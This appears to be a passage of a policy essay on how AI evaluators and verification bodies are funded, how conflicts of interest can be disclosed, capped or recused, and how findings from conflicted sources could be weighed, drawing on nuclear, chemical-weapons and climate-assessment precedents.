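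Banks, hospitals and other large users want accurate information about the models they buy, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for it. A bank can read public results without contributing, while results restricted to subscribers are of little use to the public. Users could pay for testing of ordinary products, but a verification body would need another source of funding for figures that have no commercial use.

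An endowment gives a measurement organization the most freedom. It is also very expensive. If the organization spends 4 percent of its endowment a year, a yearly budget of $B$ requires

$$\frac{B}{0.04} = 25B$$

If METR's $71 million in donation commitments were an endowment paying out 4% a year, it would provide $2.8 million annually. Matching the £66 million that the UK's AI Security Institute spends each year would take an endowment of £1.65 billion. An endowed organization is also hard to close if it becomes careless, so its board members should serve fixed terms and include people who are free to criticize it.

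### A levy of 0.1 percent

A levy could raise this kind of money every year without a large donation at the start. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Epoch AI's figures of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue and $40 billion for OpenAI's. A levy of 0.1 percent would yield

$$0.001 \times (65 + 40) \text{ billion} = 105 \text{ million dollars a year}$$

Anthropic would pay $65 million and OpenAI $40 million. Each would give up less than nine hours' worth of its yearly revenue.

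The levy would raise $105 million, which is more than the UK institute's budget of about $88 million (at $1.33 to the pound) and more than nine times CAISI's $11 million budget. Assuming an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including computing, the levy would pay for 210 evaluators. METR and Apollo Research each had at most about 50 staff when Brundage and colleagues counted them in January 2026. Hiring that many evaluators would take time because AI companies want to hire many of the same people.

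Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary version based on spending instead of revenue. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, start the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety policies. SaferAI might hope to receive some of the money, though this doesn't affect whether the proposal is sound.

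Spending is a better base than revenue for finding dangerous projects, because a company or government laboratory can train a powerful model and sell nothing. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies whose accounts are already audited by an outside firm. Whichever base a legislature chose, it should use those audited accounts rather than estimates by Epoch AI, which could itself apply for money from the fund.

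Under a voluntary levy, the risk that a company will leave could influence the fund administrator's choice of who evaluates it. If Anthropic left a fund that charged it and OpenAI 0.1 percent of revenue, the fund would lose 62 percent of its income. Adding the six leading Chinese AI companies would hardly help, because their combined AI revenue of about $11 billion would bring in only another $11 million.

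A compulsory levy removes the companies' threat to leave but creates a weaker incentive to favor them, because the fund grows with their revenue. If an alarming report reduced that revenue by 10 percent, the fund would lose $10.5 million. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the fund's budget for several years and using revenue only to divide the bill among the companies. It should also base the budget on what the work costs. Gujarat's factories paid little more than half the price of a proper audit, and the audits they got were inadequate.

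### The Simons Foundation fund

Companies can also give money to a foundation and let it choose the recipients. In October 2026, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort of this kind to help mathematicians cope with AI. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Someone has to read such work, and mathematicians could fairly ask why they should do it unpaid.

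OpenAI pledged $5 million, and the rest of the fund comes from Anthropic and the foundation, partly as resources other than money. The foundation will judge proposals and support workshops, conferences and other activities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). One aim is to develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. The fund therefore supports people who will examine its donors' work, although they will mostly check proofs rather than score models.

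OpenAI cannot choose its own reviewers under this arrangement, which is a clear improvement on the auditee-pays model. The foundation is also a good intermediary because it has supported mathematics for decades and does not need this money to survive, so it can fund a mathematician whom OpenAI dislikes. A new nonprofit that depended on the companies' donations would be in a much weaker position to do this.

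The companies still decide whether to give again. They also chose the subject, and there is no similar fund for mathematicians to study how often AI companies exaggerate their results. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply AI tools and computing to the researchers, so some may use OpenAI's models to check OpenAI's proofs. A model that missed a mistake when writing a proof could miss it again when checking it. The foundation could ask reviewers to use a different company's model, or a proof checker such as Lean. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with material for Lean.

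EconoTimes found no separate figure for Anthropic's share in the announcements, while 凤凰网 put it at $5 million in cash, computing and use of Claude. If that figure is right, the cash could be anything from almost nothing to almost $5 million. Providing a model costs its owner much less than the price it charges others, so a headline total that combines cash and model use overstates what the donors give up. The foundation could clarify the split by publishing how much cash each donor gave and the market value of its other contributions.

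### Caps on revenue from one client

Financial auditing has a simpler protection, under which the client still pays the auditor. Its rules set a threshold, commonly 10 or 15 percent, for the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. An auditor above the threshold must accept extra review or give up the client, depending on the rule. Auditors find it easier to criticize their clients when losing any one of them would not do serious damage.

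If each client may provide at most a share $c$ of an evaluator's income, $n$ clients can provide at most $n \times c$. An evaluator funded entirely by fees therefore needs at least ten clients under a 10 percent cap and at least seven under a 15 percent cap. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but few companies build the most advanced AI models.

| Number of AI companies that pay | Largest share of income under a 10% cap | Largest share under a 15% cap |
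|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

An American or British evaluator could reach ten clients more easily if Chinese developers hired it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and they note that laws on both sides restrict the movement of data. For now, a strict cap would make a specialized evaluator get much of its income from donors, governments or unrelated work.

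A cap on the share of a firm's income that can come from one client would favor big consulting firms, which could test a model for OpenAI without coming near the limit. But a firm's size is a poor guarantee of its independence. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron supplied only a small part of Andersen's worldwide income, but it mattered far more to the partners who handled its account. A cap should therefore apply to the team or office that does the work as well as to the whole firm, and it should count consulting fees.

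For AI evaluators, a cap on funding from one source should also count free tokens and computing credits at their market price. METR takes no money from companies, so a cap on cash alone would not affect it. A cap on clients alone would not limit dependence on a donor. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's listed donations is far above the share of fees that the rules would let an accounting firm receive from one client. Epoch AI could hardly have grown as it did if each donor's share had been limited to 15 percent.

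A rigid cap could prevent new evaluators from starting, because a new firm's first client supplies all of its revenue. A regulator could give new firms a few years to get below the cap and meanwhile require a second evaluator to repeat some of their work. It could also exempt payments from a compulsory pool, provided that no company could influence who received them.

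## What a funding disclosure has to contain

A measurement organization could publish a full account of its funding right away, whereas a compulsory levy needs a legislature and a revenue cap needs more clients than AI evaluators have. Many organizations already publish a partial account. It usually names the payers, which tells readers that a conflict of interest may exist, but omits most of the funding terms, which would show what a payer could have affected. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on reporting AI evaluations, similarly argues that results depend on an evaluation's technical methods and on many non-technical details of its context and design.

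### A record with ten fields

A funder can affect a finding through the choice of question, the method, access to data, permission to publish and timing. A disclosure record with ten fields would let a reader check all of these. The last column of the table below shows this record for FrontierMath as of November 8, 2024, when Epoch AI announced the benchmark.

| Field | What it exposes | FrontierMath, November 2024 |
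|---|---|---|
| Payer and ultimate source | Who could influence the choice of question | OpenAI for 300 problems; Nat Friedman for the pilot |
| Amount and share of income | How much it would cost to offend the payer | Not public |
| Purpose | Choice of question | A set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models |
| Dates | Timing | Work began around September; announcement on November 8 |
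| Ownership of the product | Control over method and data | OpenAI owns the 300 problems |
| Data access | Who could prepare for the test | OpenAI gets everything except the solutions to a planned holdout set; others need its written permission |
| Publication rights | Permission to publish | Epoch AI may publish any model's score but needs OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder |
| Payment in kind | Influence on method, and hidden income | Technical expertise from OpenAI |
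| Staff and board shareholdings | Personal reasons to favor a result | No public list |
| Previous employers | Loyalties, grudges and hopes of returning | No public list |

The amount a funder gave means little without its share of the organization's income. A $100,000 contract is 20% of income for an organization that takes in $500,000 a year, but 0.5% for one that takes in $20 million. The organization should also keep old versions of the disclosure. The FrontierMath paper did not thank OpenAI until its fifth version, and someone who reads only the latest version can't tell that the acknowledgment was added later.

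METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good model for the entry on publication rights. METR summarized the redaction terms above the findings, so readers learn about the limits on the evidence before they reach the conclusions.

### Which fields would have prevented the FrontierMath dispute

A funding disclosure needs to include more than the funder's name. The December 2024 footnote named OpenAI, but the dispute still broke out, largely over what the footnote left out.

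The entries on ownership and data access would therefore have been the most useful. If they had been published in November, readers would have known in December that OpenAI already had most of the answers to the test on which o3 scored 25.2 percent. Some would still have disliked the arrangement, but they would have had little reason to feel deceived. The mathematicians who wrote the problems needed the same information before they started work.

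Restrictions on publication rights can prevent a measurement organization from completing its record. Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI, so it could not have published the first entry in the table. An organization should refuse to sign such a contract. If it badly needs the money, it could at least insist on the right to disclose that its funder is an AI company whose models it will test. That would have warned Epoch AI's readers without identifying OpenAI.

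The fields on funding amount, shareholdings and previous employers would have changed little in this case, because the critics' main complaints did not depend on them. These fields matter more for an evaluator whose conclusions rest on judgment.

### Gaps in Epoch AI's funding page

Epoch AI's page reports donations well. It names the donor and month for each donation of $70,000 or more, and nearly always gives the amount. It also names the people behind three gifts totaling $1.1 million from donor-advised funds, which a less careful list would have credited to the charities that hold the accounts. The page is less clear about pooled money. It lists Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate donors, so readers who don't know about the fund can't tell that as much as $1.25 million of their combined gifts could have come from Tallinn.

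Epoch AI's contract entries contain only a client, a year and a short description. Without amounts, outsiders cannot work out how much Epoch AI depends on the companies it tests. Its listed donations from April 2025 to September 2026 came to about $12.2 million. If AI companies paid it $500,000 over the same period, they supplied about 4 percent of the combined total, compared with 29 percent if they paid $5 million. The page is consistent with either amount.

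Epoch AI may have good reasons to keep prices private, since clients often ask for this and a published price weakens its position in the next negotiation. Without revealing the price of any particular piece of work, it could still publish the share of its yearly income that comes from AI companies as a group, or give each client's share as a range, such as "under 1 percent" or "5 to 15 percent".

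Epoch AI's omission of terms is harder to justify. The entry for xAI reads "Model Evaluations" and omits the computing credits that xAI supplied. The entry for OpenAI's "FrontierMath Data Audit" leaves out whether OpenAI helped choose which problems to re-examine and whether it saw the corrections before its competitors did. Epoch AI publishes some terms elsewhere, such as on its benchmarks' pages, so it could fix part of the problem by collecting them in one place.

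Epoch AI also says that it may leave out engagements under $30,000 "for simplicity". On the same page, it commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". It can do both only if it discloses small engagements with companies somewhere else. $30,000 is less than 0.4 percent of what Epoch AI received in listed donations in a typical year of that period, but a small contract can give a company the same access to benchmark answers as a large one. The threshold also seems to apply to each engagement separately, so a company could pay $145,000 for five pieces of work at $29,000 each and never appear on the list. Epoch AI should disclose all engagements with companies whose models it tests, and apply the threshold to the yearly total for everyone else.

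The page does not disclose what shares individual staff and board members own or where they worked before. It does list METR as a partner in building a software engineering benchmark in 2025, a tie that is easy to overlook. METR later used a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate the pace of progress at Anthropic. This is not improper, but it means the two organizations are not entirely independent sources when cited for the same claim.

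### What existing standards require

No existing standard requires all ten fields, and none of the four main ones legally requires measurement organizations to disclose their funding. The most detailed is AEF-1, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organizations. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 is voluntary and consists of a standard and a checklist, which evaluators fill in themselves.

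Under AEF-1, an evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The company providing the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". One checklist question covers staff who work for the company or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, goes further in its account of how it applies the standard. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work, though it does not promise to publish the amount. It does not let AI developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavorable finding, and it tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also promises a time-stamped log of changes to its practices, which would suit a disclosure record too.

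Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. His most convincing objection is that the employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left OpenAI last month or has a job offer from Anthropic can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In one of his examples, METR's Frontier Risk Report credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it covers, and the report's checklist does not mention the earlier job. In another, a member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure section for the job talks, so METR evidently disclosed more than the question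 required.

He also points out that the rule on control applies to the company under evaluation but not to its competitors. Goodfire, one of the assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop Anthropic from controlling an organization that evaluates its main rival. No public information indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

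He is less fair when he contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the single page that medical journal editors need for their conflict of interest policy, because AEF-1 also covers methods, redaction and access to models.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The forum wants evaluators who work inside AI companies to have no other "significant commercial business" with them. The letter would be stronger if it replaced "significant" with a figure.

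Governments have written less about funding than evaluators have. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's member of the international network of government institutes, proposes that evaluators disclose "their relationship with the model or system developer or deployer". This non-binding proposal would have covered OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. It does not mention foundations or governments, which pay for much of the field, though its general advice to signal potential conflicts could include them. The network's joint guidance, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is also non-binding. It explains how to choose, run and debug automated tests and has no section on funding or conflicts of interest.

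The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most legal weight. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. They agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Independence under the Code broadly means that the evaluator does not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and that the company does not control the evaluator's conclusions.

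These conditions apply to the company's choice of evaluator, so they don't require a tracker or a leaderboard company to disclose anything. They also cover only dependence on the company being tested, not on donors or rival companies. Applying them takes judgment, for example about how much free computing amounts to dependence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

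### Experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict

Even with a complete record, readers must decide how far to discount a finding, and they tend to do this badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Other students acted as advisers, examining the jars more closely and sending the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed high. In one of the groups where advisers earned more for high guesses, the estimators knew about this incentive. The averages below are rounded.

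| Adviser earned more from | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice more heavily. But the advisers raised their suggestions by about $4, which was more than the extra discount, so the estimates were higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel free to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

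The participants were students in a short experiment, with no reputation to protect and no risk of being caught afterward. An AI tester who inflated a benchmark score could be caught as soon as someone repeated the test. The experiment is more relevant to private advice to a minister and to judgments that outsiders can't reproduce, such as how much risk a model poses.

Later experiments qualify this result. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A regulator reading a report alone would feel little of this pressure, but one meeting the evaluator in person might feel it. The third-party finding is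 a reason for someone other than the evaluator to publish the disclosure record.

*Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sah and Loewenstein, is more encouraging. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to decline. The advisers in the 2005 experiment had no such choice because Cain and colleagues assigned the conflicts. Measurement organizations usually do have a choice, at least until they sign a contract, so they should draft the disclosure record during negotiations, while they can still refuse a term that would look bad when published.

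### Recusal and limits on shareholding

Disclosing that an evaluator owns $500,000 of Anthropic's shares gives readers a reason to be suspicious, but it would be simpler to give the work to someone else. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) endorses recusal for anyone who directly owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. Apollo Research applies a similar rule to staff with a financial interest.

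Rules of this kind miss some conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister and takes funding from their father, who has also invested in the company. He argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch this. An open question about whether any relative or close friend would gain or lose substantially from the result would catch it if the evaluator answered honestly.

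Limiting the ban to direct ownership is sensible, because banning every indirect holding would disqualify nearly anyone with a pension. Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 in a fund that holds 2 percent of its assets in Anthropic. The evaluator's stake is $4,000, so a 10 percent rise in Anthropic's share price would be worth $400, which is unlikely to be enough for anyone to risk a career.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many experts on advanced AI own shares in AI companies, so strict rules could exclude some of the people who know most about how these companies work. How much expertise is lost depends a good deal on how broadly a rule applies. Suppose an evaluator has 50 staff, and 20 of them each own shares in one of four AI companies, five per company. A ban on owning any AI shares would exclude all 20 from all the work, while a rule against assessing a company whose shares you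 own would exclude five from each assessment.

The narrower rule lets an OpenAI shareholder assess Anthropic and gain from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise used by the two main American cardiology associations. They treat ties to a competitor's product as relevant, and panel members with such ties may join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could likewise let someone with shares in a rival explain how training runs work, while colleagues without such shares design the tests and write the conclusions.

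Selling the shares is better still, because it removes the conflict and lets the evaluator keep the expert. Until recently, former employees of AI companies often had no easy way to sell. Anthropic's listing has changed this for Anthropic shares. Once the restrictions on selling them end in 2027, an evaluator could reasonably give new recruits six months to sell.

Recusal also has to cover what the organization sells. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in the US after the Enron scandal, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. By the same logic, an evaluator should not sell a company advice on fixing the faults it finds. The evaluator would have a reason to find faults it knows how to fix, and at the next evaluation it would be judging fixes it had advised on.

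Recusal works less well for conflicts of interest that come from convictions than for those that come from owning shares, because nobody has a good way to measure convictions. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls for more research on how to measure political and ideological conflicts.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars people from one role for a while after they leave another. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for moves in both directions between AI companies and auditors. The case is stronger for people moving from a company to an auditor than for people moving the other way.

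Someone who has just left OpenAI may be asked to judge decisions that they or their friends made. Barring people from assessing a former employer's models for a year would avoid much of this problem, and they could assess other companies in the meantime, subject to the rules on shares. A much longer bar would waste their knowledge of the company's training methods, which goes out of date quickly. Disclosure can cover a longer period because it excludes nobody, so it would be reasonable to combine the one-year bar with disclosure of jobs and consulting work from the past four years.

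Moves from evaluators to AI companies are harder to control than moves the other way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that cooling-off periods restrict careers and could make it harder to recruit evaluators. A talented researcher may never join METR if it would later mean losing a year of pay at an AI company. Paying people during that year would solve this, but few nonprofits could afford to match those salaries.

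American audit law puts the burden on the audit firm instead. A firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. This rule would backfire in AI because a company could disqualify a critical evaluator by hiring one of its senior staff, and there are too few evaluators to replace it easily. It would be safer to require staff who discuss a job with a company they are assessing to report it immediately and step off the assessment, and to have a colleague recheck the recent work of anyone who leaves for a company they assessed.

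*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers rotating evaluators regularly, which keeps them from growing too close to one company. But each new team has to learn the developer's systems, and there must be enough evaluators to rotate. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve most of its knowledge of those systems.

### A public register and an outside overseer

Readers now have to look for conflicts of interest in funding pages, footnotes and checklists. A public register would put disclosure records in one place, with dates and earlier versions. A neutral registrar could also tell readers about a conflict without the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found. If evaluators had to register each assessment when it began, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, the register would also show which assessments never led to a report. A company could still withdraw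 from a project like METR's Frontier Risk Report, but the withdrawal would be public. Companies might object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model, but the registrar could at first publish only the names of the company and the evaluator.

Somebody also has to check whether the entries are true. At present, evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist about themselves, and the forum's members wrote the questions. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces overlapping boards, shared charitable funding and staff who came from AI companies among many of these members. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and had run the AI program at Longview Philanthropy. Such overlaps make it awkward for one member to accuse another of hiding a conflict, though they are hard to avoid in a small field and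 do not show that anyone is dishonest.

American accountants regulated themselves in much the same way until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the nonprofit could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. That threat would give evaluators a stronger reason to fill in the record truthfully than the forum can. The arrangement would also give the government influence over who may evaluate AI companies, so the nonprofit should have to publish its reasons for each revocation and allow an appeal to a court.

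The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one independent body both accredit and fund evaluators. This is efficient, because the body could stop funding an evaluator that hid a conflict. But it would be inspecting organizations it had chosen to fund, so each failure it exposed would count against its own judgment. Two separate bodies would cost more but would have less reason to hide each other's mistakes.

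Most of an overseer's inspectors don't need to be AI experts, so the overseer could hire them from outside the small pool that evaluators recruit from. A lawyer can compare a contract with the published record, and an accountant can trace a grant to its source or check a declaration of shares. The overseer would need AI specialists mainly to judge whether a payer had influenced a test's method, and it could borrow them for a few weeks at a time, under the same recusal rules as everyone else.

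## How a verification body could use findings from organizations with conflicts

A verification body can learn from a complete funding disclosure that a finding may be biased, but it still has to decide how to use the finding. If a tracker with American clients estimates that a Chinese developer has exceeded an agreed limit on training compute, the body could ignore the estimate, accept it, or treat it as a reason to investigate. An AI verification body could learn from nuclear inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and climate scientists, who have long faced similar choices.

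### Tips about nuclear programs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It gets most of its information from its own inspections and from the states, which send it about 700,000 accounting entries a year. It also uses scientific papers, trade data and satellite images from about 20 commercial providers, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). A small part of its information is "third party information", which a state, organization or individual volunteers about another state.

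The IAEA treats third-party information as a lead. Its staff assess whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the matter concerns safeguards. If they decide to follow it up, they always approach the state first. They can send a letter asking for clarification, carry out an inspection or, where the state's agreements allow it, visit other locations. The IAEA acknowledges that some of this information has lacked credibility and some has been accurate.

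Several states distrust this process. Since 2012, Russia in particular has asked whether third-party information makes the system biased and subjective, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). In *IAEA Safeguards*, a group of Russian and American experts (Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues) noted that the IAEA had not explained in detail how its evaluation teams avoid bias. They recommended that the agency tell member states how it corroborates outside information. This would do little harm, since they do not consider the procedures especially sensitive.

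The dispute over Iran shows how much corroboration matters. In May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). Iran replied that the main assessments came entirely from Israel, its "staunch enemy", and that some relied on inauthentic photographs and a single poor satellite image (Permanent Mission of Iran's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)).

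Iran's objection is strongest where the evidence consisted of pictures and documents that Iran could not examine. It is weaker at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, because Iran accepts that there were particles of nuclear material there and attributes them to sabotage. Israel's hostility could explain a forged photograph, but it could explain the particles only if somebody had planted them. Once there was physical evidence, the argument was no longer mainly about who had supplied the tip.

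Russia's *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, argues for a stricter rule, under which the IAEA would base its conclusions only on information it is prepared to defend in open debate. That standard is reasonable for accusing a state of a breach but far too strict for asking a question, because inspectors would have to defend a tip in public before they had found out whether it was true.

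### Chemical samples and rival laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on testing the laboratories it uses and dividing the samples, and makes little attempt to find laboratories without a national interest. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China and Iran, and many of the laboratories belonged to armed forces.

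To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW tests. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Laboratories have 15 days to report, and under the OPCW's test criteria they should identify each chemical by at least two different techniques. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample, according to conference slides published by Turkey's disaster agency, AFAD.

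Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March 2026. Only four, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had recent grades below the required standard. The five Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories had received only As since 2023. A state that distrusts a rival's laboratory can't easily call it incompetent when it has grades like these.

A good grade shows that a laboratory is skilled but not that it is honest, so the OPCW needs other safeguards for real investigations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors analyze samples on site where possible. If samples leave the country, at least two designated laboratories must analyze them. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample to analyze itself if it disputes the result. Laboratories receive the real sample with a control and a blank, in containers that don't reveal which is which, according to *Sample Proficiency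 Test exercise*, a report on a trial at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A laboratory that wanted to falsely accuse the state would therefore not know which sample to report as positive.

An AI verification body could test trackers in a similar way. Companies would carry out training runs of known size at data centers that trackers can observe only from outside, while other data centers did ordinary work and served as blanks. A tracker that raised false alarms 10 percent of the time would still get through $n$ blanks without one with probability

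$$0.9^n$$

A tracker with a false alarm rate of 10 percent would have just under a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 29 blanks. The body would therefore need about 29 blanks with no false alarms to be fairly confident that a tracker's rate was below 10 percent. Staging that many would be expensive, but the body could use past cases in which a company has since revealed what its chips were doing, provided the tracker did not already know the answer.

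Digital records are easier to divide than chemicals. Inspectors could copy a data center's training logs, leave an identical copy with the state, and send the logs to two evaluators. They would also send both evaluators logs from a known training run and from a data center that only served customers. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would show whether a copy had later been altered. It would not show that the original logs were genuine, so inspectors would still have to compare them with the data center's power use and hardware.

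### Industry sources in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rarely makes accusations, but it has to use experts and reports with interests in climate policy. In its conflict of interest policy, the IPCC (2024) says people have a conflict only if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. It calls a strongly held view a bias, which it manages by choosing authors with different views. This distinction is consistent with the argument for treating shared conviction about AI risk separately from financial interests.

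An IPCC author whose shares create a conflict can sell them or step aside from the discussions the conflict affects. In exceptional cases the IPCC may keep an author whose contribution is unique, if it can manage the conflict and publishes both the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. Otherwise it keeps conflict-of-interest declarations confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. An AI verification body should be more open, because a state accused of a breach will want to know who judged it.

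The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work but also accepts reports from companies and governments. Authors have an extra responsibility to check the quality of these sources, and reviewers can ask for copies of anything unpublished (IPCC, 2018). An outside review recommended that the IPCC flag unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources in its reports, and the IPCC agreed (IPCC, 2018).

An AI body should copy all of this except the IPCC's ban on blogs and social media as sources. It should ask whether it can check a figure, wherever the figure first appeared. SemiAnalysis reported the delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack on X, and Epoch AI publishes many of its figures on its own website. Peer review can take longer than a training run, so a body that waited for journals would often learn of a breach after the model was finished.

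### Three uses for an outside finding

A verification body can combine these rules into a graded procedure that requires more support for a finding as the consequences for the accused state become more serious.

| Requirement | To prompt a question | To support a request for clarification | To count as evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The source's name, main payers and ties to any party | The full ten-field disclosure record | The full record, after an outside overseer has checked it, and declarations from everyone who reviewed the finding |
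| Data access | The finding itself | The body sees the data and method, in confidence if necessary | The body and the accused state see everything the finding depends on |
| Replication | None | The body repeats the calculation | Two tested measurers, whom the body selects, separately reach the same result from the raw data |
| Corroboration | None | One source with a separate origin | The body's own inspection; if the state refuses one, two further sources with separate origins and different kinds of evidence |

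The requirements for asking a state a question are low, because a question is private, implies no suspicion, and may settle the matter at once. A newspaper article, or a tip from an investor betting against a new data center's owner, could be enough for the body to ask how many chips the data center contains. To discourage a rival from flooding it with tips, the body could record how often each source's tips led nowhere.

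A request for clarification is formal, and the state has to answer it by a deadline, so the body should see the data behind a finding before basing a request on it. For example, METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could prompt a question as published, but it could not support a request unless Anthropic let the body read the redacted evidence. The same would apply to an estimate of a factory's yield if the analyst refused to reveal the method.

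Evidence of a breach has to hold up when a government with a great deal to lose disputes it. Inspectors could use secret intelligence to decide where to look, but it could not count as evidence of a breach unless the government that supplied it let the accused state see it. This rule would sometimes protect a guilty state, because governments often prefer to keep a source secret. But if accused states could not see the evidence, they could make the same complaint about every future finding that Iran made about the IAEA's.

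The verification body should have an alternative to inspection that doesn't depend on the state's help, because a state in breach could otherwise block verification by refusing access. Refusal should not itself prove a breach, since a state may have military secrets in the same building.

Findings should also expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a count of the chips in a data center is of little use after the owner installs another 20,000.

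### How a source's interests change the odds

An interest can make a source either too quick or too slow to report a breach, and the body should read its reports accordingly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the probability of a breach after a source has reported one:

$$P(\text{breach} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{b \times s}{b \times s + (1-b) \times f}$$

$b$ is the probability, before the report, that a breach occurred, $s$ is the share of real breaches that the source reports, and $f$ is the share of innocent cases that it reports as breaches. In the table, $b$ is set to 10 percent. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for AI trackers.

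| Source | Breaches it reports | False alarms | Probability of a breach after a report | Probability of a breach after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Inclined to accuse | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| Reluctant to accuse | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

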